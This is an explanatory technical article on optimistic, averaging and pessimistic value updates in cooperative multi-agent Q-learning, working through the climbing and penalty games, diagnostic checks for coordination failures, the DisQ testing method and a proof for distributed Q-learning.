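# Optimistic and pessimistic value updates in cooperative multi-agent Q-learning

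## Valuing one's own action when teammates' actions are hidden

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error and all receive the same reward. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) gives the examples of robots mapping a room together and wireless beacons forming a network. Many methods build on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run reward, called the Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When several agents act at once, the reward for an action also depends on what the others do. An agent that cannot see the others' actions has to combine all the different results of one action into a single Q-value. An optimistic rule gives the good results more weight, a pessimistic rule gives the bad ones more weight, and ordinary Q-learning treats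 them alike. The choice of rule can determine whether the team finds its best joint behaviour.

The climbing game, from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998), shows the difficulty. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the matching cell of a three-by-three table.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
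|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest payoff, 11, requires both agents to play a. If one plays a and the other b, both receive −30. Action c always yields between 0 and 6. Suppose the row agent has played a ten times and received 11 three times, −30 three times and 0 four times. It has no information about why the payoffs differed. The best payoff is 11, the average is −5.7 and the worst is −30, and each is a defensible estimate of a's value.

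### The model and the ordinary update

The general setting is the Markov game. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) defines it by a number of agents, a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At each step, every agent $i$ observes the state $s$ and chooses an action $a_i$. These choices form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_i, a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ denotes the teammates' actions. The joint action determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state $s'$. The game is fully cooperative when all agents have the same reward function. The climbing game is a special case with a single state.

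Claus and Boutilier distinguished two kinds of agent that might learn in such a game. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions and updates them without regard to what the others did. A joint-action learner sees the others' actions after each round and keeps a value for every joint action, so it has more information but must store many more values. Matignon and colleagues point out that with seven agents and six actions each, independent learners store 42 values per state between them, while a table over joint actions needs $6^7$, or 279,936. In robotics, recognising a teammate's action from sensor readings is also often hard.

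An independent learner that uses ordinary Q-learning makes this update after each step:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{u} Q_i(s',u) - Q_i(s,a_i)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the shared reward, the learning rate $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. This kind of update, called a backup, carries the estimated value of the next state back to the action that led there. The term also covers planning methods that compute such updates from a model of the environment, as in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (2013). Misjudging an action in a late state therefore also distorts the values of the actions before it. Wei and Luke note that coordination failures can affect an agent through these backed-up values as well as through the immediate reward.

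The climbing game has no next state, so the update reduces to $Q(a_i) \leftarrow Q(a_i) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a_i))$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and action a starts with a value of 0. If the partner plays b once, the value falls to −3. If the partner then plays a three times in a row, the value rises to −1.6, then to −0.34, and passes its starting point only on the third round, when it reaches 0.79.

### Why a central controller has the easier problem

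A central controller could pick both agents' actions. This would turn the problem into a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single learner, in which the expected reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the learner's own action, and this dependence stays the same over time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that any fully cooperative Markov game becomes such a process when one controller chooses joint actions, and that its optimal value equals the best that any joint policy can reach. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the climbing game, the controller has nine joint actions to try. When it tries (a, a), it records 11, and the result is unambiguous because it chose both actions. The controller also has the usual single-agent guarantee, described by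 Amato (2026) in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that Q-learning converges if the agent observes the state, explores properly and lowers its learning rate over time.

The equivalence concerns the value of the best joint action, not how separate agents would each find their part of it. For instance, if two joint actions tie for best, agents that choose separately may pick parts of different ones unless they share a convention for breaking ties. The climbing game has only one best joint action, so such ties cannot explain its difficulty.

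It comes from what an independent learner's rewards measure. Garrido-Merchán proves that such an agent does face a Markov decision process if its teammates' policies $\pi_{-i}$ stay fixed. The reward in that process is an average over what the teammates do:

$$R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\, R(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Solving it gives the agent the best reply to its teammates' current behavior, which may be a poor guide to what the team could achieve if they changed too. Teammates do change during training, so the averages drift while the agent is estimating them, and the single-agent guarantee no longer holds. Amato calls it an open question under what assumptions independent Q-learning converges, and to what. Claus and Boutilier do give a convergence theorem for repeated games with one state. If exploration fades in the right way, play settles on an equilibrium, a joint action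 that no agent can improve on by changing only its own part, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the best equilibrium.

### Maximum, average and minimum

Suppose for a moment that the agent knew the value $Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})$ of every joint action. It would still have to turn these values into a ranking of its own actions. It could take the maximum over what its teammates might do, the average under some estimate of their policies, or the minimum:

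$$\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \min_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

For the row agent in the climbing game, with a partner that picks uniformly at random, the results are as follows.

| Row agent's action | Maximum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **11** | −6.33 | −30 |
| b | 7 | −5.67 | −30 |
| c | 5 | **1.67** | **0** |

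Only the maximum ranks a first. The average ranks it last, although a is the row agent's part of the best joint action. The column agent's values differ a little (its averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67), but it makes the same choices. Random partners are also a natural starting assumption, because agents explore roughly uniformly before they have learned anything.

The success of the maximum here is no accident of the payoffs. The largest of an agent's own maxima is by definition the largest value in the whole joint table,

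$$\max_{a_i}\,\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

so an action with the highest maximum always belongs to some best joint action. Neither the average nor the minimum has this property. An independent learner cannot compute the maximum directly, of course, because it never sees $a_{-i}$. When payoffs are deterministic it can get there by remembering the best result that each action has produced, which is the idea behind distributed Q-learning.

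The average is still the right measure of what an action earns now. Against a partner that plays at random, a loses 6.33 per round on average and c earns 1.67, so an agent that insists on a gives up 8 points a round. The maximum measures what an action could earn if the teammates learned to match it, so an agent that acts on the maximum risks losing points if they don't.

Averaging over teammates' hidden actions produces relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer a worse joint action because its individual actions yield higher average payoffs against arbitrary partners. Penalties make this worse, but it can arise without them. In an example from Wei and Luke, two agents each choose a, b or c, and the rows of the payoff table are 10, 0, 0; 0, 5, 6; and 0, 6, 7. No payoff is negative, and (a, a) has the highest. But against a partner choosing uniformly at random, the three actions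 average 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so each agent favours c.

The climbing game is named for the way agents move step by step to better joint actions. In Claus and Boutilier's runs, the two agents first settled on (c, c), worth 5. The row agent, still exploring occasionally, found that b earned 6 against a partner playing c, and switched. The column agent then found that b earned 7 against b, and also switched. They stayed at (b, b) because reaching (a, a) requires both agents to switch at once, and if only one switches to a, the team's reward falls from 7 to −30. Other games do not allow even this partial climb. Garrido-Merchán works through one in which matching pairs give rewards of 10, 6 and 4, and a mismatch between the first two actions carries a penalty of 20. Averaging against a random partner again favours the third action, but here an agent that switches away from it alone gets 0, so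 the agents stay at 4.

Agents that see their teammates' actions often do no better than agents that don't, if they still average over those actions. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners learned the value of each joint action but weighted these values by how often the partner had chosen each action in the past, and they performed only somewhat better than independent learners in a simple coordination game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar result for methods that adjust a policy directly. In expectation, a critic (the component that scores actions during training) that sees every agent's action changes each agent's policy in the same direction as a critic that sees only that agent's own action. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) includes two versions of a learner that differ in how they use joint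 values to choose actions. Both keep the same table over 25 joint actions and update it in the same way, but in one version each agent acts on the average over its partner's five actions, while in the other it acts on the best joint action.

### How often the partner must play its part

The average does come round to a once the partner plays a often enough. Let the partner choose a with probability $p$ and split the rest equally between b and c. The row agent's averages are then

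$$\text{a: } 26p - 15, \qquad \text{b: } 6.5 - 36.5p, \qquad \text{c: } 2.5 - 2.5p.$$

For the row agent, action a has a higher average than c when $28.5p > 17.5$, or $p$ above about 0.61. Action b has the highest average only when $p$ is below about 0.12. For the column agent, the average of a is also $26p - 15$, but c averages $5.5 - 5.5p$, more than it does for the row agent, because it earns 6 when the row agent plays b. Action a therefore overtakes c only when $31.5p > 20.5$, which raises the threshold to about 0.65.

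A partner that plays at random chooses $a$ one time in three. An averaging agent has reason to choose $a$ only if its partner does so nearly twice that often, and the partner faces the same condition. Once both agents have settled on $(a, a)$, however, average backups tolerate a surprising amount of exploration. Under ε-greedy exploration, an agent picks a uniformly random action with probability ε and its highest-valued action otherwise, so a partner that has settled on $a$ plays it with probability $1 - 2ε/3$. That stays above both thresholds as long as ε is below about 0.52. Average backups can therefore sustain the best joint action even when half of all moves are random, but they have trouble reaching it.

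The threshold also depends on the equal split between b and c. If the partner plays only a and c, either agent should prefer a as soon as $p$ passes 0.31. If it plays only a and b, the threshold is about 0.73 for the row agent and 0.77 for the column agent. So a looks bad mostly because of how often the partner plays b, which turns a into a loss of 30. Someone debugging a team of independent learners can usually log every agent's actions, even though the agents cannot see them, and these frequencies are more useful than the reward curve for working out why a good action looks bad.

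### Other meanings of optimism and pessimism

In single-agent reinforcement learning, where the term was used earlier, "optimism" means assuming that unexplored actions are good. An agent may start with high values for all its actions, or add a bonus to those it has rarely tried, so that it tests everything before settling on one. This optimism fades with experience. If both agents in the climbing game start with every value at 20, they will each try action a many times, but each try moves its value towards its average reward, and under random play c still ends up with the highest value. Optimism about teammates does not fade in this way. An agent that values each action by the best reward it has received for it will keep valuing a at 11 even after a thousand tries that earn less.

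Acting on optimistic estimates and acting on average ones can lead to different behaviour even in a one-step game. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents that had an exploration bonus and received a reward of 8 or 5 with equal probability. Agents that acted on the upper part of their estimated range of returns, favouring actions that could turn out well, did better than agents that acted on the average. The paper warns that this advantage may not carry over to longer tasks, where always seeking risk can break up the team's cooperation.

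Optimism about teammates can enter through the value update, the choice of action, or the assumed ability of the partner. An optimistic backup changes the learned value, so it no longer predicts the reward the agent will actually get. Claus and Boutilier left the values unchanged and used the maximum over teammates' actions only to choose what to do, a rule they called Optimistic Boltzmann exploration. It did badly in a game with two equally good joint actions because neither agent considered which one the other was likely to choose. Weighting the maximum by the estimated probability that the teammate would play the matching action fixed this. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps a separate optimistic estimate to guide exploration. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), the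 "optimistic" baseline assumes a fully capable partner but uses the ordinary Q-learning update.

"Pessimism" also has two meanings. Pessimism about teammates means valuing an action by the worst outcome the others' actions could produce. This suits games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and minimax-Q, an algorithm for such games, assumes that the opponent will choose the most harmful action. In the climbing game, where agents share a reward, a pessimistic agent picks c, which guarantees at least 0 but gives up the reward of 11. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more generally that this kind of conservatism can keep a cooperative team from its best joint solution.

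Caution about noisy estimates addresses a different problem, which a lone agent also has. The Q-learning target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often too high by chance. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the target is on average 0.5 too high. *QSIM* (2026) presents a method to counter this overestimation in multi-agent Q-learning. The problem deserves most attention when a neural network supplies the values, because their quality then depends on the network's training time and settings, as *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions. More and better data reduce this error but do not change the −30 that a worst-case rule assigns to action a. A designer can combine caution about estimates with optimism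 about teammates, and an agent that lowers its estimates to allow for noise may still rank action a first.

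## Finding out which coordination problem a task has

Taking the maximum over teammates' actions works in the climbing game because each joint action has a fixed reward and only one joint action is best. The rule can fail in the many tasks that lack one or both of these properties.

In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (2007), Fulda and Ventura described three coordination problems. An agent may fail to learn the best reply to its teammates. An action may look best to an agent although a different action belongs to a better joint action, which they called action shadowing. Several joint actions may also tie for best, so the agents must settle on the same one. They proved that a cooperative team plays optimally if none of these problems occurs. If every agent plays its best reply and there is no shadowing, each agent's action is part of some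 best joint action. If there is also only one best joint action, the agents' actions together form it. Avoiding all three problems is sufficient but not necessary for optimal play, so a team can still do well in a task with ties.

Matignon and colleagues kept shadowing and ties (which they call the Pareto-selection problem) and added three reasons why an agent's estimates go wrong: teammates change their policies, rewards or transitions are random, and teammates explore. Wei and Luke also consider deception, where a high immediate reward leads to poor later states.

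### A good joint action that looks bad on average

Relative overgeneralisation does not always appear in the immediate rewards. In one of Wei and Luke's games, the first step gives zero reward whatever the agents do, and their joint action only determines the next state. The table gives the highest reward the team can get in that next state.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
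|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Row plays b | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Row plays c | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Against a random partner, a averages 1.67, b averages 2 and c averages 2.33, so an averaging agent picks c and misses the 5.

The two formal definitions of shadowing give different results for this game. For Matignon and colleagues, (c, c) shadows (a, a) if the worst result when one agent leaves (a, a) is lower than the worst result when one agent leaves (c, c). These results are −30 and 0 in the climbing game, but both are 0 here, so (c, c) does not shadow (a, a) under this definition, yet averaging agents still go wrong. Under Fulda and Ventura's definition, the action that currently earns an agent the most shadows any joint action worth more than the most that action can bring. Action c can bring at most 4, so it shadows (a, a).

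### Best joint actions that do not mix

The penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, is the usual example of miscoordination. The designer can set the penalty, k.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Row plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row plays c | k | 0 | 10 |

When k is 0 or less, (a, a) and (c, c) tie for best. If each agent independently picks a or c with equal probability, the team's average reward is (10 + k)/2, which is 5 when k is 0 and −45 when k is −100. Garrido-Merchán points out that combining parts of different best joint actions can give an arbitrarily bad result.

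Actions a and c both have a maximum of 10, so the maximum can't help an agent choose between them, but the average can. If the partner plays a with probability $p$ and c with probability $q$, the average for a exceeds the average for c by $(10-k)(p-q)$, so the average favours whichever of the two the partner plays more often. Fulda and Ventura call this emergent coordination. An agent that keeps only its best outcomes loses this information and needs another way to break ties.

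The size of the penalty k also affects which coordination problems the game has. Against a random partner, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 and b averages 0.67, so b looks best once k falls below −8. The game has only miscoordination at k = 0, but it also has relative overgeneralisation at k = −10, the value in Wei and Luke's version. A designer who raises the penalty for clashes to make agents more careful can therefore create a second problem.

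Ties in a later state can lead an agent to make the wrong choice in an earlier one. In a game by Boutilier, with Wei and Luke's rewards, one agent chooses between a safe route that gives 5 and a route to a state where the reward is 10 if the two agents pick the same action and −10 if they don't. The second route is better only if they match more than 75% of the time. Agents that choose at random between two actions match half the time and average 0, so the first agent learns to avoid the second route, even though it would give 10 if they coordinated.

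### Outcomes that vary by chance

Another of Wei and Luke's games has the same expected values as their table above, but its transitions are random. The pair (a, a) reaches a state worth 10 half of the time, (c, c) reaches it 40% of the time, and the other combinations of b and c reach it 30% of the time. Pairing a with b or c never reaches it. All three actions eventually lead to 10, so an agent that remembers only its best outcome cannot tell a from b or c. An averaging agent still prefers c.

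Random rewards can do more harm than this by making an agent rank the wrong action first. In the partially stochastic climbing game, (b, b) gives 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. Because 14 is higher than the 11 that (a, a) always gives, an agent that ranks actions by their maximum reward prefers b. An agent that has received −30, 14, 0 and 6 for the same action cannot tell which differences came from its partner and which from chance.

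### Teammates that learn and explore

In the penalty game with k = −10, action a is worth 6 on average if the partner plays a 80% of the time and c 20%. If the partner's learning reverses these proportions, a is worth −6. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs seven more plays of a, on average, before its estimate drops below zero, and with a rate of 0.01 it needs 69. With a higher rate, the agent tracks the partner faster but also reacts more strongly to a single exploratory move that doesn't reflect a change in the partner's policy.

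Such moves become common as teams grow. If each of $n$ agents explores independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that at least one of them explores is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Matignon and colleagues use the term "global exploration" for the probability that at least one agent explores. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is about 0.10 for two agents and about 0.40 for ten. Under ε-greedy exploration, a random choice sometimes lands on the agent's usual action, so the probability that at least one agent departs from its usual action is somewhat lower. For ten agents with three actions each, it is 0.29.

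Suppose a team receives 10 when everyone plays a and −100 otherwise, and each agent explores 5% of the time, always playing something other than a when it does. In a team of two, a averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 for an agent that plays it. In a team of ten, an agent's nine teammates all play a only 63% of the time, so a averages −30.7. The learned policy is optimal, but a's low average value can lead agents to abandon it, which makes things worse for the rest. Matignon and colleagues call this a vicious circle that can destroy an already optimal policy.

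In most of their experiments they kept the global exploration near 0.1, and they suggest pairing it with a learning rate of about 0.1. For ten agents, the individual $\varepsilon$ is then about 0.01. The number of agents used in this calculation should include only those that can affect the same outcome. One of their tasks uses 270 actuators to push an object across a surface, but at most 16 can act on it at once. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, at least one of the 270 explores on 13% of steps, but at least one of any given 16 explores on fewer than 1%.

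### High rewards that lead to poor states

In Wei and Luke's "Heaven and Hell" game, two agents start in a good state. If both play a, they receive 20 but move to a state where the quickest way back is a step with a reward of −10. If both play b, they receive 15 and then need a step with a reward of 0 to return. If they choose different actions, they receive 10 and stay in the good state. Staying averages 10 per step, compared with 5 for playing a together and returning, and 7.5 for playing b together and returning.

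With a discount factor of 0.9, staying permanently is worth 100. Taking the 20 once, returning and then staying is worth 92, and taking the 15 once is worth 96. Below a discount factor of 0.5, the order reverses, and taking the 20 is worth more than staying. Whether a task is deceptive therefore depends partly on how far ahead the designer wants the agents to look. A central controller would face the same trade-off between immediate and later rewards, so optimism about teammates does not address it.

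### Checks before and after training

The table lists checks in the order in which to run them. The first three need a simulator that can return to a chosen state and accept commanded actions.

| Check | Telling result | Likely problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one joint action | Rewards or next states differ | Random rewards or transitions | 10 to 300 steps per joint action |
| Hold one agent's action and vary its teammates' | Maximum and average rank its actions differently | Relative overgeneralisation | The same repeats for every joint action tried |
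| | Several joint actions tie for best, and mixing them loses reward | Miscoordination | None beyond the above |
| Rank joint actions by immediate reward, then by full return | The rankings differ | Deception | Full episodes for each joint action |
| Switch exploration off after training | Return jumps | Teammates' exploration | A batch of episodes |
| Freeze all agents but one and go on training it | Its values stop drifting | Changing teammate policies | Part of a training run |
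| Compare predicted with realised return | Prediction is too high | Randomness, miscoordination or noisy estimates | None beyond the exploration-free episodes |
| Change several agents' actions together | Return rises although no single change helps | Relative overgeneralisation | Grows steeply with team size |

Ten repeats of a joint action are enough to reveal a fifty-fifty payoff in all but about one case in 500. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens 1% of the time takes about 300. The variance of one agent's reward when its teammates vary then splits into two parts:

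$$\operatorname{Var}(r\mid s,a_i)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid s,\mathbf{a})\right]}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,\mathbf{a}]\right)}_{\text{teammates}}$$

For action b in the partially stochastic climbing game, with a random partner, the variance of the reward is about 313, and chance accounts for only 16 of it, or 5%. That is still enough to mislead an agent that keeps its best outcome, because chance produces the reward of 14. So it is worth comparing the highest single reward with the highest average reward of any joint action, which here are 14 and 11. In tasks with several steps, the next states need the same comparison, since all the randomness may be in the transitions.

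Trying every joint action is easy with two agents that have three actions each, but it is impractical for large teams. A designer can then vary the actions of only those agents that affect one another, or try a sample of joint actions. Ranking joint actions by full return also requires a reasonable policy for the later states, because a poor policy will make a good first action look bad.

Episodes run without exploration after training show what the team can do without random moves. Repeating them during training shows whether the policies are stable. Matignon and colleagues ran one such trial after every learning trial in their pursuit tasks and found that ordinary Q-learners' policies kept changing in quality. Freezing the teammates' policies helps explain such swings, because the remaining agent then has an ordinary single-agent problem.

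The predicted return is an agent's highest Q-value in the starting state, and the realised return is the average discounted return over the exploration-free episodes. An agent that keeps its best outcome predicts 14 in the partially stochastic climbing game but gets 7. In the penalty game it predicts 10 but gets k if its partner has settled on the other optimum. The earlier test for randomness can distinguish these two cases. If the prediction is too low, it is usually because average backups include the lower returns caused by exploration during training.

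Relative overgeneralisation may leave no such discrepancy. Agents that have settled on (b, b) in the climbing game predict a reward of 7 and receive 7. Stable learning doesn't rule out bad coordination either. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents shared one Q-learning network in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their values converged reliably even where cooperation collapsed. In that game, however, unlike in a shared-reward task, an agent can gain at its partner's expense.

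Changing the agents' actions by hand can reveal improvements that the learned values don't show, such as switching both agents from b to a in the climbing game. From (a, c) in the penalty game, either agent can restore the reward of 10 by switching alone, but if both switch, their actions are mismatched again. This pattern indicates miscoordination. If one agent can improve the result alone and there is no such mismatch when both switch, that agent has not learned its best reply.

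With ten agents and five actions each, every state has 40 possible changes by a single agent and 720 by a pair, not counting repeats. Testing pairs may still not be enough. In a penalty game that Matignon and colleagues built for larger teams, five agents can settle on three playing b and two playing c, for a reward of 2, and three of them must switch to a together to reach 10.

Counting specific events is a complementary method that takes less work. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a task-allocation environment in which they could count how often agents chose the same task and how many then lost a turn. Policies with nearly identical returns differed substantially in how they coordinated. *Coordination Matters* recommends dividing such counts by the number of opportunities for conflict and reading them alongside the number of completed tasks, since agents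 that do very little also rarely clash.

### Disagreement between agents' values

In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker introduce DisQ, which uses differences between agents' Q-values to choose which starting states to test. Agents with a shared reward should estimate roughly the same return from the same state, so large differences suggest a coordination failure. DisQ takes each agent's highest Q-value in a starting state and adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of agents. It runs a test episode only if the total exceeds a threshold, set at the 90th percentile of 25 calibration episodes. Screening a state takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

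They tested teams in four environments, some with one network shared by all agents and some with a separate network for each. An episode counted as a failure if its return was in roughly the lowest 5% of that team's returns from random starting states. In a task where one agent tells another which landmark to go to, with separate networks, random testing found failures in 5.0% of episodes, and adding DisQ raised this to 11.4%. A genetic algorithm that searched for difficult starting positions found failures in 10.8% of episodes alone and 22.7% with DisQ. When six agents had to spread out to cover landmarks, adding DisQ to random testing raised the failure rate only from 5.0% to 6.9%. With three agents sharing a network in the same environment, DisQ found failures in 3.4% of episodes, fewer than random testing alone. DisQ made no significant difference to failure rates in a game where a knight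 and a wizard fight zombies, because the starting positions hardly affect the result.

The method depends on well-trained values. For partly trained teams with a shared network, random testing with DisQ often found fewer failures than random testing alone. Many failures also start without a large disagreement. With two landmark-covering agents and separate networks, 22% of failures began with one, 60% developed one later and 18% never had one. Watching for disagreement throughout the episode would catch 82% of these failures but would also flag 38% of successful episodes. Since failures are rare, only about 12% of flagged episodes would be failures, roughly twice the base rate. With a shared network, this monitoring would not separate failures from successes.

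Agents can also agree and still be wrong. In one case, two agents predicted returns of about −40 that differed by only 4.5, just over the threshold of 3.79. The actual return was −83, so each prediction was off by about ten times the difference between them. In the penalty game, two agents that keep their best outcomes would each expect 10 while playing (a, c), so they would not disagree at all. The same would be true of agents that had settled on (b, b) in the climbing game.

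The failure measure has a similar limit. It compares a team only with its own usual performance, so it would not flag a team that always plays the same inferior joint action. The authors also acknowledge that a low return may come from one agent acting badly rather than from a clash between agents. When two agents with separate networks had to cover landmarks, collisions occurred in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others. DisQ is therefore best used after the other checks, to choose which episodes to examine, and only once the Q-values predict returns reasonably well.

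## Keeping only the best outcome: distributed Q-learning

*An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) introduced distributed Q-learning, in which each agent remembers only the best result that each of its own actions has produced. Riedmiller's group wanted to train teams for simulated robot soccer. Each of the eleven players can choose from more than 300 commands at every step, which gives a team over $300^{11}$ joint actions (Riedmiller, Merke and colleagues, 2001, *Karlsruhe Brainstormers*). The players can see the situation that results, but not which commands their teammates chose.

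### The value rule and the policy rule

Each agent keeps a table of values $Q_i(s,a_i)$ and a separate policy $\pi_i(s)$ that names one action for each state. All values start at the same low number, and the first policy is arbitrary. Each step then goes as follows.

1. Each agent observes the state $s$ and plays $\pi_i(s)$, or sometimes a random action in order to explore.
2. The agents receive the shared reward $r$ and observe the next state $s'$.
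3. Each agent computes the usual Q-learning target, $r + \gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u)$.
4. If the target is higher than the current value of the action it played, the agent replaces the value with the target. Otherwise it leaves the value alone.
5. If the action named by the policy no longer has the highest value in $s$, the agent switches its policy to the action that does.

Step 4 is the optimistic backup in its extreme form:

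$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{u} Q_i(s',u)\right\}$$

The update has no learning rate to tune. If the row agent in the climbing game starts with a value of −30 for action a and then receives rewards of −30, 0, 11 and −30 for it, the value after each reward is −30, 0, 11 and 11.

In step 5, the policy should change only when the new value is the highest in that state, which is easy to get wrong in code. Amato describes the agent as storing the action that produced the latest update. *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives pseudocode for single-state games that likewise moves the policy to any action whose value has just risen. An agent that followed either version literally would switch from action a, with a recorded value of 11, to action c the first time c earned 5.

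### Why each table equals the joint maximum

The proof has two parts. The first compares the agents with an imaginary observer who does see the joint actions. The observer keeps one table $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, starts it at the same low number and applies the same rule, replacing an entry only when the new target is higher. The claim is that at every moment, for every agent,

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

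This holds at the start, because all entries are equal. Suppose it holds before some step in which the agents play $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and reach $s'$. Taking the maximum over the agent's own actions on both sides gives $\max_u Q_i(s',u) = \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}')$, so the agent and the observer compute the same target, $y$. The agent's new value is then

$$\max\{Q_i(s,a_i),\,y\} = \max\Big\{\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\;y\Big\},$$

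which is also the largest entry for $a_i$ in the observer's table after the observer has raised the entry for $\mathbf{a}$ to $y$, or left it if it was already higher. Nothing else in either table changes in that step, so the claim still holds afterwards.

The second part, which requires a deterministic game, shows that the observer's table converges to the true values $Q^*$. Each joint action then has one reward and one next state, so $Q^*(s,\mathbf{a}) = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^*(s',\mathbf{a}')$. If no entry starts above its true value, no target is above it either, so the table never overshoots. Let $D$ be the largest shortfall in the table. After the agents try a joint action, its entry falls short by at most $\gamma D$. Entries never go down, so one pass through every joint action in every state reduces the largest shortfall to at most $\gamma D$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 passes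 bring it below a tenth of its original size. In a single-state game like the climbing game, one pass is enough.

Each agent's value for an action converges to the best outcome the team can get when the agent plays that action. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) summarises the guarantee as convergence to team optimality when the state dynamics and costs are deterministic. The guarantee still holds if the starting state is random, because the agents observe it before they act.

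The guarantee also requires the agents to try every joint action in every state repeatedly. In the climbing game, two agents that explore with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and currently favour other actions play (a, a) once in 900 rounds on average. If they act entirely at random during training, they play it once in nine rounds. Agents that average their rewards would learn to prefer c from random play, but in distributed Q-learning a bad exploratory move changes neither the values nor the policy. Matignon and colleagues therefore describe the algorithm as robust to teammates' exploration. Random play still scales badly, since ten agents with three actions each would play a single best joint action about once in 59,000 rounds.

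Remembering the best outcome helps little if the agent has seen only a few outcomes. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, studied this with an evolutionary algorithm rather than Q-learning. The algorithm kept a population of candidate actions for each of two agents and scored each action by the highest reward it earned with a fixed number of partner actions. The game had a broad peak with a reward of 950 and a narrow one with a reward of 1,050. With the same total number of trials, runs ended at an average of 960, close to the lower peak, when each score used one partner action. The average rose to 1,031 with five partner actions and 1,042 with ten. They also plotted how the rewards look to an agent whose partner's choices cluster around the lower peak. Even when each action was scored by the maximum of 20 rewards, the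 higher peak did not appear in the plot.

### How the policy rule settles ties

In the penalty game with k = −10, both agents learn the values 10, 2 and 10 for actions a, b and c. If each agent breaks the tie between a and c at random, only two of the four combinations give a reward of 10.

The policy rule breaks the tie by keeping whichever optimum the agents find first. In the following run, both agents start with every value at −10, the row agent's policy is b, and the column agent's is c. The joint actions are exploratory.

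| Round | Joint action | Reward | Row agent's values (a, b, c) | Column agent's values (a, b, c) | Policies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (b, c) | 0 | −10, 0, −10 | −10, −10, 0 | (b, c) |
| 2 | (b, b) | 2 | −10, 2, −10 | −10, 2, 0 | (b, b) |
| 3 | (c, c) | 10 | −10, 2, 10 | −10, 2, 10 | (c, c) |
| 4 | (a, a) | 10 | 10, 2, 10 | 10, 2, 10 | (c, c) |
| 5 | (a, c) | −10 | 10, 2, 10 | 10, 2, 10 | (c, c) |

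In round 4, the value of action a rises to equal that of c for both agents, but neither switches because c is still among the best actions. If they had tried (a, a) before (c, c), they would have settled on (a, a) instead.

This works in general because, by the equality proved above, every agent's highest value in a state equals the observer's highest value, so it rises for all agents on the same step. Each agent then has exactly one action with the new highest value, the one it has just played, so the random choice among the best actions that Wei and Luke describe has only one option. The agents' policies therefore always form the joint action that last raised the maximum. In a game with several states, two equally good joint actions may overtake each other in value as later rewards propagate back, and the agents then switch together.

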